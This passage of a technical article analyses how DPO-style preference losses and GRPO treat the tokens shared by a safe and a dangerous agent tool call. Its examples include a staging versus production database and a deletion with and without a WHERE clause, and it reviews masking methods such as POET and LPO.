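and the 390 coefficients add up to about $0.0049\beta$. One token of the safe value has a coefficient of $\beta/400 = 0.0025\beta$. Measured this way, the prefix receives almost twice as much weight as a token of the value that the pair is supposed to teach.

With $P$ shared tokens, the ratio of these two quantities is $P(T^- - T^+)/T^-$. If the prefix makes up nearly the whole call, the ratio is close to the difference in length, $T^- - T^+$. Two extra tokens then give the prefix about as much total weight as two tokens of the safe value, whether the calls have 100 or 1,000 tokens.

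### Why confident tokens hardly move

As with the suffix tokens, the push on a token's logit scales with both its coefficient and $1 - p$, where $p$ is the token's probability, so near-certain JSON tokens get very little. If all 390 tokens have a probability of 0.999, their pushes add up to about $0.000005\beta$. The push on the logit of the first safe token is about $0.0025\beta$, about 500 times as large.

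The push is larger on a prefix token that the model predicts with less confidence. If the model gives the tool's name a probability of 0.4, the push is $0.0000124\beta \times 0.6$, or about $0.0000075\beta$, which is still more than 300 times weaker than the push on the argument.

The total can be considerable when the agent writes its reasoning before the call and the builder copies the same reasoning into both responses. Prose is much less predictable than JSON. If its tokens have an average probability of 0.7, the pushes on a 390-token prefix add up to about $0.0015\beta$, more than half the push on the argument. But these pushes are spread over many tokens, and their effects on the shared weights need not all be in the same direction.

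Larger relative differences in length also matter more. Suppose an agent should delete one order from a database, using a tool that takes the whole command as an argument. The safe command ends with the condition `WHERE id = 4417`, while the dangerous one omits the condition and deletes every order. If the safe call has 50 tokens, the dangerous call has 40, and they share the first 35, the coefficient on each shared token is $-0.005\beta$. If the tool's name has a probability of 0.4, training pushes its logit down with a strength of $0.003\beta$, which is 12% to 15% of the push on the first differing token.

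### Why a longer safe call pushes the prefix down

The minus sign in this example comes from averaging over calls of different lengths. If the log-probability of the shared prefix rises by one nat, the average of the 50-token chosen call rises by 1/50 and that of the 40-token rejected call by 1/40. The rejected call's average rises more, so the loss goes up. Training can lower the loss by making the prefix less probable, and the prefix includes the choice of tool. The pair therefore teaches the agent to add a condition to the deletion, but also makes it slightly less likely to use the database tool at all.

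The opposite happens when the rejected call is longer. In the payment example, the dangerous amount of 10000 takes one more token than the safe amount of 100, so training makes the shared prefix more probable. Neither effect depends on whether the tool was the right choice.

Upward pushes fade as training proceeds and downward pushes grow, so the two directions are not quite symmetrical in the long run. The direction also matters when many pairs share it. Safe calls may often be longer than dangerous ones because they include precautions, such as a condition on a deletion, a deeper folder path, or a flag for a trial run. A dataset built around such precautions would push in the same direction across many pairs.

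Builders can check this before training by averaging $1/T^+ - 1/T^-$ over the pairs for each tool. Changing $\beta$ doesn't help, because it multiplies the coefficients of the prefix and the argument equally.

### Which losses the software averages

Hugging Face's training library, TRL, sums log-probabilities in its default DPO loss. Its treatment of IPO is less clear. IPO is a loss that pulls the margin towards a fixed target using a squared error, instead of always rewarding a larger margin:

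$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(\Delta - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

Yuan and colleagues reported in 2024 that TRL averaged the log-probabilities for IPO, and that the original IPO paper did not, although the researchers who proposed IPO later said averaging worked better. According to Hugging Face's manual in March 2026, TRL still averaged for IPO and summed for DPO. By August, the manual's IPO entry no longer specified which method TRL used, so builders need to check the code in their installed version.

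Whether IPO sums or averages log-probabilities matters a great deal for a pair of calls that differ in one argument. TRL's $\beta$ plays the role of $\tau$ and defaults to 0.1, which makes the target 5. With summed log-probabilities, the loss reaches its minimum when the margin is 5 nats, which limits the change in the odds of `staging` against `production` to a factor of about 150. With averages over 400-token calls, the total margin would have to reach 2,000 nats, so the loss sets no practical limit on how far one token pair can move. Averaging also brings back the prefix coefficient when the calls differ in length.

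TRL now also has a `sigmoid_norm` option, credited to SimPO, which divides by the number of tokens that the token mask leaves in the loss. The default $\beta$ is 0.1 here too. Switching to this option without changing $\beta$ would reduce the initial push on the database name in a 400-token call from 0.05 to 0.000125.

TRL also keeps only the first 1,024 tokens of a sequence by default, which can remove the signal entirely. Agent prompts are often long; in the Davinci-Tool pairs, the shared history alone averaged about 3,340 tokens. If the database name comes after the cut, the two truncated sequences are identical, so the DPO loss for that pair stays at 0.693 and its gradient is zero.

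### Cutting both calls to the same length

Making the lengths equal would also restore the cancellation. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025; a different Xiao from the first author of *InfoPO*) do this for other reasons in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. Their method, POET, cuts the longer response in each pair to the length of the shorter one and leaves the loss unchanged. The final version appeared in July 2026 in the Findings of ACL, a computational linguistics conference.

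The POET paper argues that the first tokens of a response largely determine its quality but have little weight in a sum or average over hundreds of tokens. To test this, the paper's experiment cut 1,000 pairs of chat responses at various points and had models complete them. The difference in quality appeared early and grew more and more slowly with length. The paper also proves that training on equal-length beginnings has the same optimum as training on whole responses. The proof requires the exact value of each unfinished response, which nobody can compute, so in practice POET reuses the label of the full pair.

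The method improved length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 with both losses:

| Model | DPO | DPO with POET | SimPO | SimPO with POET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 12.9 | 24.7 | 20.0 | 24.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 16.9 | 28.4 | 28.0 | 33.8 |

Equal length mattered more than brevity. When the team instead cut each response to a fixed share of its own length, the Mistral model reached at most 17.2 with DPO. POET did not always help, and in one comparison with SimPO it lowered the win rate by 2.8 points. In that dataset, the better response remained better after the cut in only 93.8% of pairs, compared with at least 98.5% in two datasets where POET helped.

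POET's largest gain came in a safety test. Xiao, Chen and colleagues trained models on pairs in which the chosen response was the safer one, then gave them 500 harmful requests. POET raised the share of safe responses from 45.2% to 82.1% for Mistral and from 78.3% to 87.3% for Llama. The researchers say this is because a refusal and a compliant answer usually differ from the start.

A one-argument pair is nearly the opposite case, because its two calls are identical until the dangerous value. Xiao, Chen and colleagues warn that POET may not work when the decisive token comes near the end of a response, but they say developers rarely use preference losses for such tasks. Tool calls may be an exception, since *TOUMAII* contains 4.5 million tool-calling pairs.

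The problem they warn about is less serious here than it sounds. In the example with 400 and 402 tokens, POET removes only the last two tokens of the rejected call, which are probably closing punctuation. It always keeps the first differing token unless one call is identical to the beginning of the other, which cannot happen with two different, complete JSON calls. With SimPO, the shared prefix then cancels exactly again, but the push on the argument is still divided by 400. Almost nothing changes with DPO, because the prefix already cancelled. There is no reason to expect gains like those on chat or refusals.

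The cut does more harm in the deletion example, where it shortens the chosen call from 50 tokens to 40. This keeps the word `WHERE` but may remove the order number. If it does, the agent would still learn to begin a condition, but the pair would no longer directly train it to finish the condition correctly. Setting TRL's `ld_alpha` option to 0 has nearly the same effect without changing the data, because it masks all tokens beyond the length of the shorter response.

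Giving early tokens more weight can weaken the safety signal more than cutting off the end of the call. Xiao, Chen and colleagues compare POET with D²PO, which multiplies each token's term by a weight that shrinks with its position, typically by 2% per token. Tokens at the same position have the same weight in both calls, so the shared prefix still cancels. But after 390 shared tokens, the weight on the database name is about 0.0004.

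## Which other training losses keep the cancellation?

The gradient on the shared prefix cancels when a loss multiplies the gradients of the two calls by the same number. DPO always does this, and so do several related losses. Others give the chosen call a larger coefficient, often on purpose, and the difference between the coefficients leaves a gradient on every token of the prefix. The same arithmetic applies to online reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from groups of its own responses instead of fixed pairs.

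### The coefficient rule

The prefix coefficient $d_w - d_l$, introduced earlier, follows from the general loss formula of Yuan and colleagues. With $\ell^+$ and $\ell^-$ for the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected calls, that formula is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\big[\,m\big(h_w(\ell^+) - h_l(\ell^-)\big) + \Lambda(\ell^+)\,\big]$$

The functions $h_w$ and $h_l$ rescale the two log-probabilities, $m$ turns their difference into a score, and $\Lambda$ is an optional reward for the chosen call alone. In DPO, $h_w$ and $h_l$ both multiply by $\beta$, and there is no $\Lambda$.

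By the chain rule, a training step moves the parameters in the direction $d_w\nabla_\theta \ell^+ - d_l\nabla_\theta \ell^-$, where

$$d_w = m'(\cdot)\,h_w'(\ell^+) + \Lambda'(\ell^+), \qquad d_l = m'(\cdot)\,h_l'(\ell^-)$$

Splitting each log-probability into the prefix's part, $\ell_s$, and the rest, $\ell_{r^+}$ or $\ell_{r^-}$, gives

$$(d_w - d_l)\,\nabla_\theta \ell_s + d_w\nabla_\theta \ell_{r^+} - d_l\nabla_\theta \ell_{r^-}$$

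The prefix's coefficient is therefore the chosen side's coefficient minus the rejected side's. Training directly makes the prefix more probable if this difference is positive and less probable if it is negative.

Another test for cancellation needs no derivatives. A more probable shared prefix raises both log-probabilities by the same amount, so the prefix cancels if adding the same amount to both never changes the loss.

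### Which losses pass

The table applies the rule to the losses in that formula and to two one-sided losses. Some signs in Yuan and colleagues' printed formulas are inconsistent, so the entries use the signs that make each loss favour the chosen call. The constant $\lambda$ weights the extra term for the chosen call.

| Loss | Coefficient on the prefix | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | Both calls have the coefficient $\beta\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$. |
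| R-DPO (DPO with a length penalty) | 0 | The penalty is a constant for each pair, so it changes only the common factor. |
| IPO with summed log-probabilities | 0 | The squared error depends only on the margin. |
| Hinge loss without a likelihood term | 0 | The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-probabilities. |
| SLiC-HF (hinge loss with a likelihood term) | $\lambda$ | The extra term rewards every token of the chosen call. |
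| CPO (similar to DPO, but with a likelihood term and no reference model) | $\lambda$ | The extra term is the same as in SLiC-HF. |
| DPO-Positive | above 0 or 0 | A penalty applies only while the chosen call is less probable than under the reference model. |
| SimPO | 0 only for equal lengths | Each call has its own divisor. |
| RRHF (length-normalised hinge loss with a likelihood term) | $\lambda$ for equal lengths | The likelihood term remains even when the divisors match. |
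| KTO, SPPO | varies | Each call has its own term in the loss. |
| Supervised training on the chosen call | 1 | There is no rejected side to subtract. |
| Penalty on the rejected call's log-probability | −1 | There is no chosen side to offset it. |

A zero in the table holds throughout training. If IPO's margin overshoots its target, both coefficients turn negative together, so the prefix still cancels. In a hinge loss, both coefficients become zero once the gap passes its threshold, and the pair has no further effect.

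A likelihood term can train the prefix as strongly as the argument. Suppose $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are both 0.1 in CPO, and the model gives the tool's name a probability of 0.40, `staging` 0.90 and `production` 0.02. The push on the logit of the tool's name is $0.1 \times (1 - 0.40) = 0.06$, and the push on that of `staging` is about 0.05.

DPO-Positive, as Yuan and colleagues describe it, is more selective, but its penalty depends on the probability of the whole chosen call. If the prefix's log-probability falls by 0.05 nats while the probability of `staging` rises from 0.90 to 0.95, a gain of 0.054 nats, the whole call becomes slightly more likely. The penalty therefore stays off, and nothing restores the prefix's probability.

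In Yuan and colleagues' experiments on summaries, DPO and R-DPO tended to make both responses less probable. All four losses with a term for the chosen response (CPO, DPO-Positive, RRHF and SLiC-HF) consistently made that response more probable. This fits the larger coefficient on the chosen response, but the curves cover complete responses, so they don't show what happened to any opening the two responses share.

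The same team proposes dividing each response's gradient by its own norm, so that the chosen response gains probability and the rejected one loses it. This also breaks the cancellation unless the two norms are equal. The team observed that the rejected gradient usually has the larger norm, which would give the rejected call the smaller coefficient and make the prefix more likely.

### Losses that score each call separately

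KTO measures how much each call's log-probability has changed from the reference model and compares that change with a common baseline. It can therefore learn from single calls labelled good or bad. With $c^+$ and $c^-$ for the two changes, $z$ for the baseline and $\sigma'$ for the slope of the logistic function, the coefficients are

$$d_w = \lambda_w\beta\,\sigma'\big(\beta(c^+ - z)\big), \qquad d_l = \lambda_l\beta\,\sigma'\big(\beta(c^- - z)\big)$$

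At the start of training, the changes and the baseline are all zero, so the prefix cancels if the weights $\lambda_w$ and $\lambda_l$ are equal. Later, the slopes differ a little. For example, if the probability of `staging` has risen from 0.90 to 0.95 and the probability of `production` has fallen from 0.02 to 0.005, with $\beta$ at 0.1 and the baseline still at zero, the coefficients differ by about half a percent.

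The weights $\lambda_w$ and $\lambda_l$ matter much more. Developers tune them to the dataset, and if $\lambda_w$ is 1.5 times $\lambda_l$, the prefix gets an upward push about half as strong as the downward push on the rejected ending. Even with equal weights, the two pushes cancel only approximately if the software puts the two calls in different batches, because the model changes between batches.

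SPPO pulls the chosen call's log-probability towards a large positive target and the rejected call's towards an equally large negative one. Yuan and colleagues write the loss as

$$(\ell^+ - \beta^{-1})^2 + (\ell^- + \beta^{-1})^2$$

The prefix coefficient is then $-2(\ell^+ + \ell^-)$, which is positive because log-probabilities are negative. For the log-probabilities −0.56 and −5.81 from the earlier example, it is 12.7. If $\beta^{-1}$ is 1,000, the coefficient on each ending is about 2,000, so the prefix coefficient is only 0.6% as large.

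This version leaves out the reference model. If the loss instead uses changes in log-probability from the reference model, the coefficient becomes $-2(c^+ + c^-)$ and starts at zero. If the prefix's log-probability falls by 0.5 nats, both changes fall by 0.5 and the coefficient rises by 2. SPPO would then tend to raise the prefix's probability again, though only weakly.

### Token-level DPO and its stop-gradient

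Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, add a term for how far the model's predictions have moved at each position. They measure this with the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they differ. For each response, they sum it over all positions:

$$D(y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

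The first version of their loss is $-\log\sigma\big(\beta\Delta - \beta[D(y^-) - D(y^+)]\big)$. Each KL term depends only on the text before its position. The two calls have the same text before the database name, so their KL terms are equal and cancel throughout the prefix and at the name itself.

The second version multiplies the bracket by a constant $\alpha$, usually 0.5, and puts a stop-gradient on $D(y^+)$, so the software still computes that value but treats it as a constant when computing the gradient. Zeng and colleagues made this change because the gradient of $D(y^+)$ tends to push the model further from the reference model on chosen responses, and they preferred stable training to speed.

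With the stop-gradient, the two KL values still cancel on the prefix, but the gradient of $D(y^-)$ remains and pulls the prefix back towards the reference model. In units of the common step size, the pull on a token's logit is $\alpha$ times the difference between its reference probability and its current probability. If the probability of the tool's name has fallen from 0.40 to 0.30 and $\alpha = 0.5$, the pull is $0.5 \times 0.10 = 0.05$ upward. The pull is zero at the start of training and again once the probability returns to 0.40, whereas a likelihood term would keep pushing it towards 1.

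The same pull applies at the database name, but it hardly weakens the safety signal. When the probability of `staging` has risen from 0.90 to 0.95, the pull subtracts 0.025 from an upward push of 1.

On a dialogue dataset, the second version matched human preferences in 67.3% of cases, compared with 60.1% for the first version and 59.4% for DPO. It also produced more varied responses than either. Ordinary dialogue responses don't necessarily share long openings, so these results provide little evidence about the effect on a shared prefix.

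### When an uneven coefficient helps or harms

Fodeh and colleagues add a likelihood term to raise the probability of the prefix, which helps when the prefix is correct but the model gives it a low probability. If `staging` has a probability of 0.95 after the prefix, raising the prefix's probability from 0.40 to 0.80 doubles the probability of the correct call from 0.38 to 0.76.

Before adding a likelihood term, the builder must check that the shared prefix is worth reinforcing. If both calls make the same poor choice of tool, that choice cancels out of the DPO loss, but a likelihood term would train the agent to repeat it.

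A penalty on the rejected call alone has the opposite effect. Suppose a team collects dangerous calls from incident logs and trains the agent to make them less probable, without pairing them with safe calls. Each token's push is again proportional to one minus its probability:

| Part of the dangerous call | Probability | Downward push |
|---|---|---|
| Tool name | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 250 JSON tokens, in total | 0.999 each | 0.25 |
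| `production` | 0.02 | 0.98 |

The push on the harmless tool name is more than 60% as strong as the push on the dangerous database name, so the agent would learn to avoid running migrations at all, as well as to avoid production. The push on the tool name grows as its probability falls, and training would have no stopping point because a penalty on the log-probability has no minimum.

KTO has the same weakness if a dataset contains dangerous calls without their safe counterparts, although its logistic curve limits how strongly it lowers the probability of those calls. Adding the safe call fixes the problem when the two calls have equal coefficients. Moving the prefix into the prompt also protects the choice of tool, because the penalty then starts at the database name, but it doesn't directly raise the probability of `staging`.

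### Groups of sampled responses

Reinforcement learning can keep the cancellation too. In GRPO, a widely used method, the model samples a group of responses to each prompt, and a program gives each one a reward. A response's advantage $A_i$ is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. This advantage is the coefficient of every token in the response. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* that this penalises even the good steps of a solution that goes wrong only in its last step.

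That penalty disappears for tokens that the whole group shares, because the coefficient on a shared prefix is the sum of the advantages, which is zero by construction. Suppose an agent writes eight calls that are identical up to the database name. Seven use the staging database and earn a reward of 1, and one uses production and earns 0. The advantages are 0.378 for each safe call and −2.646 for the dangerous one. Since $7 \times 0.378 = 2.646$, the advantages cancel on the shared prefix.

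The prefix does get a push if only some of the responses share it. Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove that giving each response its own advantage is equivalent to giving shared tokens the average advantage of the responses that contain them. Suppose six of the eight calls use `run_migration`, five of them on staging and one on production, while the other two use a wrong tool and earn nothing. The group's average reward is 0.625 and its standard deviation is 0.484. For the six calls that share the prefix, the average reward is 0.833, so the average advantage is

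$$\frac{0.833 - 0.625}{0.484} \approx 0.43$$

Training reinforces the choice of the right tool because the group contains worse alternatives. A DPO pair can't do this when both calls use the same tool.

But a group with identical rewards has zero advantages, so it produces no update. With a mistake as rare as one call in 10,000, nearly every group that uses the right tool would have identical rewards.

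### How length and clipping break the balance

The theorem of Sullivan and Koller assumes that every token in the group has the same weight, whatever the length of its response. They describe this as standard in common training packages. The original GRPO instead divides each response's terms by its length $T_i$, so the prefix coefficient becomes

$$\sum_i \frac{A_i}{T_i}$$

As with SimPO, the coefficient on each token of the shared opening is zero if all the responses are the same length, but usually not otherwise. Suppose two safe responses have 600 tokens each, because the agent explains its precautions after the shared opening, and two dangerous ones have 300 each. The advantages are +1 and −1, so each token in the opening has a coefficient of $2/600 - 2/300 = -1/300$. Training therefore pushes these tokens down as strongly as an equally uncertain token that appears in only one dangerous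 response.

Sullivan and Koller also assume a single update on each batch of fresh samples. Some training runs reuse a batch and multiply each advantage by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability at sampling time. A shared token has the same ratio in every response, so its updates still cancel at first. But once the ratio leaves a set range, a clipping rule stops some of them. If the token has become much more probable, the rule stops the updates from good responses, while those from bad responses still lower its probability. If it has become much less probable, only the updates that raise its probability remain.

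Many versions of GRPO also penalise the KL divergence from the reference model. This penalty has the same sign in every response, so it does not cancel on the prefix.

### Masking the prefix after a reset

In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) deliberately create groups of solutions that share a prefix. When the model fails a problem, they ask it to identify the first wrong step in its solution, then sample several new continuations from the point just before that step. Training compares the continuations' rewards and masks out the shared prefix, so the update falls on the tokens that differ.

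The prefix would cancel without a mask if every token had equal weight. But the team divides each response's loss by its number of unmasked tokens, so without a mask, responses of unequal length would leave a remainder on the prefix. The mask removes this remainder and also reduces the divisor for the remaining tokens. With an 800-token prefix and a 1,700-token continuation, the divisor falls from 2,500 to 1,700, so each later token's weight rises by 47%.

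The team measured the push on each token's logit during a short coding run of 11 training steps. Each step included both masked groups and ordinary groups, whose responses started from the original prompt and had no mask. On prompts where both kinds of group gave a signal, the average push per token was larger in the masked groups at 10 of the 11 steps, typically by a factor of 1.21. However, the run didn't compare the same responses with and without a mask, and continuations after a failed start may differ in other ways, such as how certain the model is of each token.

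The full method also gave the best score on seven of ten reasoning benchmarks for one model and on six of ten for another. In the coding test, it reached a given pass rate two to three times as fast as GRPO, though each training step took about 1.5 times as long on average.

These gains seem to depend more on the choice of where to restart than on the mask. When Samanta and colleagues kept the same mask but restarted from a random step instead of the first wrong one, the method performed about as well as ordinary GRPO.

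### Rewarding a good prefix

Other researchers want the shared steps to gain probability. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,000 failed solutions to math problems and found that 88% contained at least one correct step before the first error. On average, the correct part made up 34% of the steps.

They describe the case in which a correct and an incorrect solution share their first steps as a "gradient conflict", because one solution pushes those steps up and the other pushes them down. Their method uses a separate model to find the first wrong step and gives part of the correct beginning a reward of 0.5, compared with 1 for a fully correct solution. The shared steps then no longer cancel. The method raised average scores across eight mathematics tests:

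| Model | GRPO | With reward for the good prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9 | 44.8 |

The reward also applies to good beginnings that no correct solution shares, and to groups in which every solution fails, so breaking the cancellation is only one possible source of the gain.

Rewarding the whole correct beginning had the side effect of teaching the model to split its reasoning into many small steps, so that more of its text came before the first error. Liu and colleagues reduced this by leaving the last part of the correct beginning unrewarded. An agent that reasons at length before a tool call could learn to do something similar.

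Finding the good steps can also take a lot of compute. One approach estimates the value of each step by sampling several continuations from it. In Singh and colleagues' main experiment, on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, these continuations made up 91% of all generated tokens. The approach beat plain GRPO by 1.5 points after the same number of updates, but it was 14.3 points behind when both had generated the same number of tokens, and 7.8 points behind after equal training time. Liu and colleagues' method adds only about 10% to the time per step. A tool call with one deliberately edited argument needs no search, because the builder already knows where the error begins.

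## Is masking the shared tokens redundant?

Masking the shared prefix is redundant under standard DPO. A token mask is a list of zeros and ones marking which tokens enter the loss, and DPO's subtraction already cancels the terms for the prefix tokens. Masking the shared suffix does change training, because the terms for those tokens don't cancel. If the loss divides by length, whether a mask is redundant also depends on which tokens count toward that length. Several teams report large gains from masks or token weights, but most of their experiments also change something else.

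### What a mask does in each part of the call

A token mask changes only which tokens count toward the loss. The model still reads the masked tokens, so the user's request and the function name remain in its context when it predicts the database name.

Masks are a special case of token weights, which can take any value. Let $w^+_t$ and $w^-_t$ be the weights at position $t$ in the chosen and rejected calls, and let $a_t$ again be a token's log-ratio, the change in its log-probability from the reference model. The margin becomes

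$$\Delta_w = \sum_{t=1}^{T^+} w^+_t a^+_t - \sum_{t=1}^{T^-} w^-_t a^-_t$$

In the shared prefix, the log-ratios are the same in both calls, so each position contributes $(w^+_t - w^-_t)\,a_t$, which is zero whenever the two weights are equal. Ordinary DPO gives both copies of each shared token a weight of 1 and a prefix mask gives both a weight of 0, so the two methods produce identical updates.

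The mask has two minor side effects. It removes the small remainder that dropout and rounding leave in the update. It also changes the training charts, because the logged reward for each call no longer includes drift in the prefix, even though that drift continues.

A faulty mask can cause a problem that plain DPO does not have. Suppose a misplaced boundary makes the software mask the function name in the chosen call but not in the rejected one. The name then has weight 0 in the chosen call and 1 in the rejected call, so training lowers its probability. If that token has a probability of 0.40, the push on its logit is $0.6k$, where $k$ is the push on `staging`.

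For the suffix, write $\Delta_d$ for the part of the margin that comes from the differing span and $\Delta_s$ for the part that comes from the suffix. A training step without a mask moves the parameters in the direction

$$\beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta(\Delta_d + \Delta_s)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \Delta_d + \nabla_\theta \Delta_s\big)$$

and a step with a suffix mask moves them in the direction

$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta_d)\,\nabla_\theta \Delta_d$$

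*Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* gives the same decomposition for a different mask. Masking the shared tokens removes the suffix gradient and also changes the factor that scales the whole pair. At the first step both parts of the margin are zero, so the push on the database name is the same with or without the mask. Later it can differ in either direction. If the name has added 20 nats to the margin, the suffix has added 5 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the factor is 0.076 without the mask and 0.119 with it, so the mask strengthens the push. If the suffix has instead subtracted 5 nats, the factor without the mask is 0.182, so the mask weakens the push.

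Masking the shared tokens helps mostly where the model is uncertain about them. In the earlier calculation, the chosen call gained 0.12 at the database name and lost 0.24 at `true`, in units of $k$. A suffix mask keeps the gain and removes the direct loss. It changes almost nothing on closing brackets, because the model is already nearly certain of them. The drawback is that the pair no longer makes deletion less likely after the agent has written `production`.

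### Which tokens the divisor counts

Under length normalisation, a mask can either keep the divisor unchanged or reduce it to the number of unmasked tokens. The table compares these two options with summed DPO.

| Region masked in both calls | Summed DPO | Divisor counts all tokens | Divisor counts unmasked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared prefix | No change | Removes a remainder if the lengths differ; otherwise no change | Removes any remainder and raises the coefficient on later tokens |
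| Shared suffix | Removes real terms and changes the weight on the pair | The same | The same, and raises the coefficient on the other tokens |

The two divisors can differ greatly. Suppose a mask leaves only a one-token database name in a 400-token call. The coefficient on the name is $\beta/400$ if the divisor counts all tokens and $\beta$ if it counts only unmasked tokens.

A larger coefficient doesn't always mean a larger push. SimPO has no reference model, so its loss may produce almost no push on a pair that the model already gets right. In the earlier example with $\beta = 2.5$ and $\gamma = 1.4$, the initial push on `staging` in a 400-token call was 0.0050. With one token in the divisor, the score $M$ is about 9.5, far above its target, and the push falls to 0.0007. If the model were undecided between the two names, changing the divisor from 400 to 1 would raise the push from 0.005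 to 2.

Training would therefore be weakest on rare mistakes, where the agent is usually right already. DPO with length normalisation avoids this because its margin starts at zero for every pair. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and only the name unmasked, the push is 0.05, the same as in summed DPO.

### How a diff can hide the dangerous token

One obvious way for a builder to decide which tokens to keep is to run a diff, a standard program that lists what one sequence contains and the other lacks. It works well when one value replaces another, but less well when one value contains the other.

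| Chosen / rejected value | Kept in the chosen call | Kept in the rejected call |
|---|---|---|
| `staging` / `production` | `staging` | `production` |
| `100` / `10000` | nothing | `00` |
| `/srv/app/tmp` / `/srv/app` | `/`, `tmp` | nothing |

In the last row, the dangerous call first differs at its closing quotation mark. Both calls contain that mark, so the diff counts it as shared and masks it. The rejected call then contributes nothing to the loss.

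Without the rejected side, the push on the logit of the `/` before `tmp` is only $k(1 - p)$, where $p$ is the token's probability. If the agent already writes the full path 99.9% of the time, the push is $0.001k$. Plain DPO gives the full $k$, because lowering the rejected token's probability also raises the safe token's logit. The diff therefore removes nearly all of the training signal about a rare and destructive mistake.

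The problem is less severe in the payment example in the middle row. Its loss still pushes `00` down at almost full strength, and most of the probability taken from `00` goes to the token that closes the JSON. The problem is worst when the safe value is the longer one. A builder can avoid it by always keeping the first differing token in both calls, even if the same token appears later in the other call.

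### A mask for secure code

The most direct test of masking comes from code security. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) introduces Localized Preference Optimization (LPO), which compares a secure and an insecure program only on the tokens where they differ. The team had OpenAI's GPT-4o write about 10,000 pairs of short Python programs, in which one program has a security weakness and the other fixes it with as few changes as possible. Automatic checkers still found problems in 37.4% of the fixes. One round of revision by GPT-4o cut this to 12.7%.

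The models first learned, by ordinary training, to explain the weakness and then write the secure program. Preference training followed, with the same explanation in both responses. With $m^+_t$ and $m^-_t$ equal to 1 for tokens that a diff marks as different and 0 elsewhere, the compared quantity is

$$M = \frac{\beta}{T^+}\sum_t m^+_t \log \pi_\theta(y^+_t \mid x, y^+_{<t}) - \frac{\beta}{T^-}\sum_t m^-_t \log \pi_\theta(y^-_t \mid x, y^-_{<t})$$

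and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(M - \gamma) - \alpha\sum_t (1 - m^+_t)\log \pi_\theta(y^+_t \mid x, y^+_{<t})$$

The last sum is a likelihood term, which raises the probability of all the other tokens in the secure response.

LPO builds on SimPO, and its formula divides by the full length of each response. The two programs usually differ in length, so LPO's prefix mask is not strictly redundant. The secure programs average 20.4 lines and the insecure ones 17.8. If we assume that token counts are proportional to line counts and ignore the explanation, SimPO without the mask would push each prefix token down with a coefficient about 15% as large as the one on a secure-code token.

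The team trained four models with 2.7 to 7 billion parameters and checked the programs the models wrote for security problems. The table gives the percentage of valid programs with at least one problem on one of four tests. All the methods in the table used the new data.

| Model | Ordinary training | DPO | SimPO | LPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 29.3 | 27.5 | 28.8 | 20.9 |
| CodeLlama | 31.1 | 29.9 | 32.9 | 15.6 |
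| Mistral | 27.4 | 27.8 | 27.6 | 14.7 |
| StarCoder2 | 31.6 | 31.8 | 32.0 | 11.4 |

LPO did best in 15 of 16 combinations of model and test. The exception was Phi-2 on the Asleep at the Keyboard test, where 73.9% of programs had problems with LPO, against 64.1% with DPO. The headline result, 19–40% fewer insecure programs, compares models trained on the new data with baselines trained without it, so it includes the effect of the data as well as the mask.

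The improvement also carried over to types of weakness missing from the training pairs. When the team removed every pair about the types that two tests cover, StarCoder2 wrote insecure programs 16.6% of the time on the test in the table, compared with 11.4% when trained on all the data and 56.3% before this training.

### What the mask contributed on its own

The StarCoder2 ablations, in which the team removed one component at a time, come closer to isolating the mask.

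| StarCoder2 run | Insecure programs (%) | Coding problems solved on the first try (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training only | 31.6 | 38.2 |
| SimPO, no mask | 32.0 | 38.3 |
| Mask, no likelihood term | 8.0 | 27.4 |
| Full LPO | 11.4 | 38.9 |

The team presents the SimPO run as LPO without its mask. That run also lacks the likelihood term and uses different values of $\beta$ and $\gamma$, so comparing it with full LPO doesn't isolate the mask's effect. The masked run without the likelihood term is a better comparison for SimPO because it uses the same $\beta$ and $\gamma$. Between those two runs, insecure programs fell by 24 percentage points and solved problems fell by 11.

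Even this comparison may be confounded by the learning rate. The team reports that LPO needed a higher learning rate than the other preference methods, within a range that spans a factor of ten. The SimPO model ended almost exactly where ordinary training had left it, as one would expect if its steps were too small. The team explains LPO's gain by arguing that a loss over all tokens dampens the signal from the few that matter. But the mask leaves the divisor unchanged, so it does not raise the coefficient on any differing token. The gain must have another source, such as the removal of conflicting updates or the larger steps.

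Without the likelihood term, the models tended to write code that did not parse or made no sense. A security checker may find no flaws in such code, so some of the fall to 8.0% may reflect broken code rather than safer code. Adding the likelihood term restored the coding score but made security slightly worse.

LPO removes the shared tokens from the comparison, but its likelihood term on the chosen response still trains them about as strongly as the comparison trains the differing tokens. With the published settings, $\beta = 10$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, the comparison gives a differing token in a 200-token secure response a coefficient of at most $10/200 = 0.05$. If the likelihood term is a plain sum, as in the formula, it also gives each shared token in that response a coefficient of 0.05.

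The evidence comes from pairs that differ in much more than one argument. The diff marks 26% of the tokens in the secure programs and 16% in the insecure ones.

### Extra weight on the differing part

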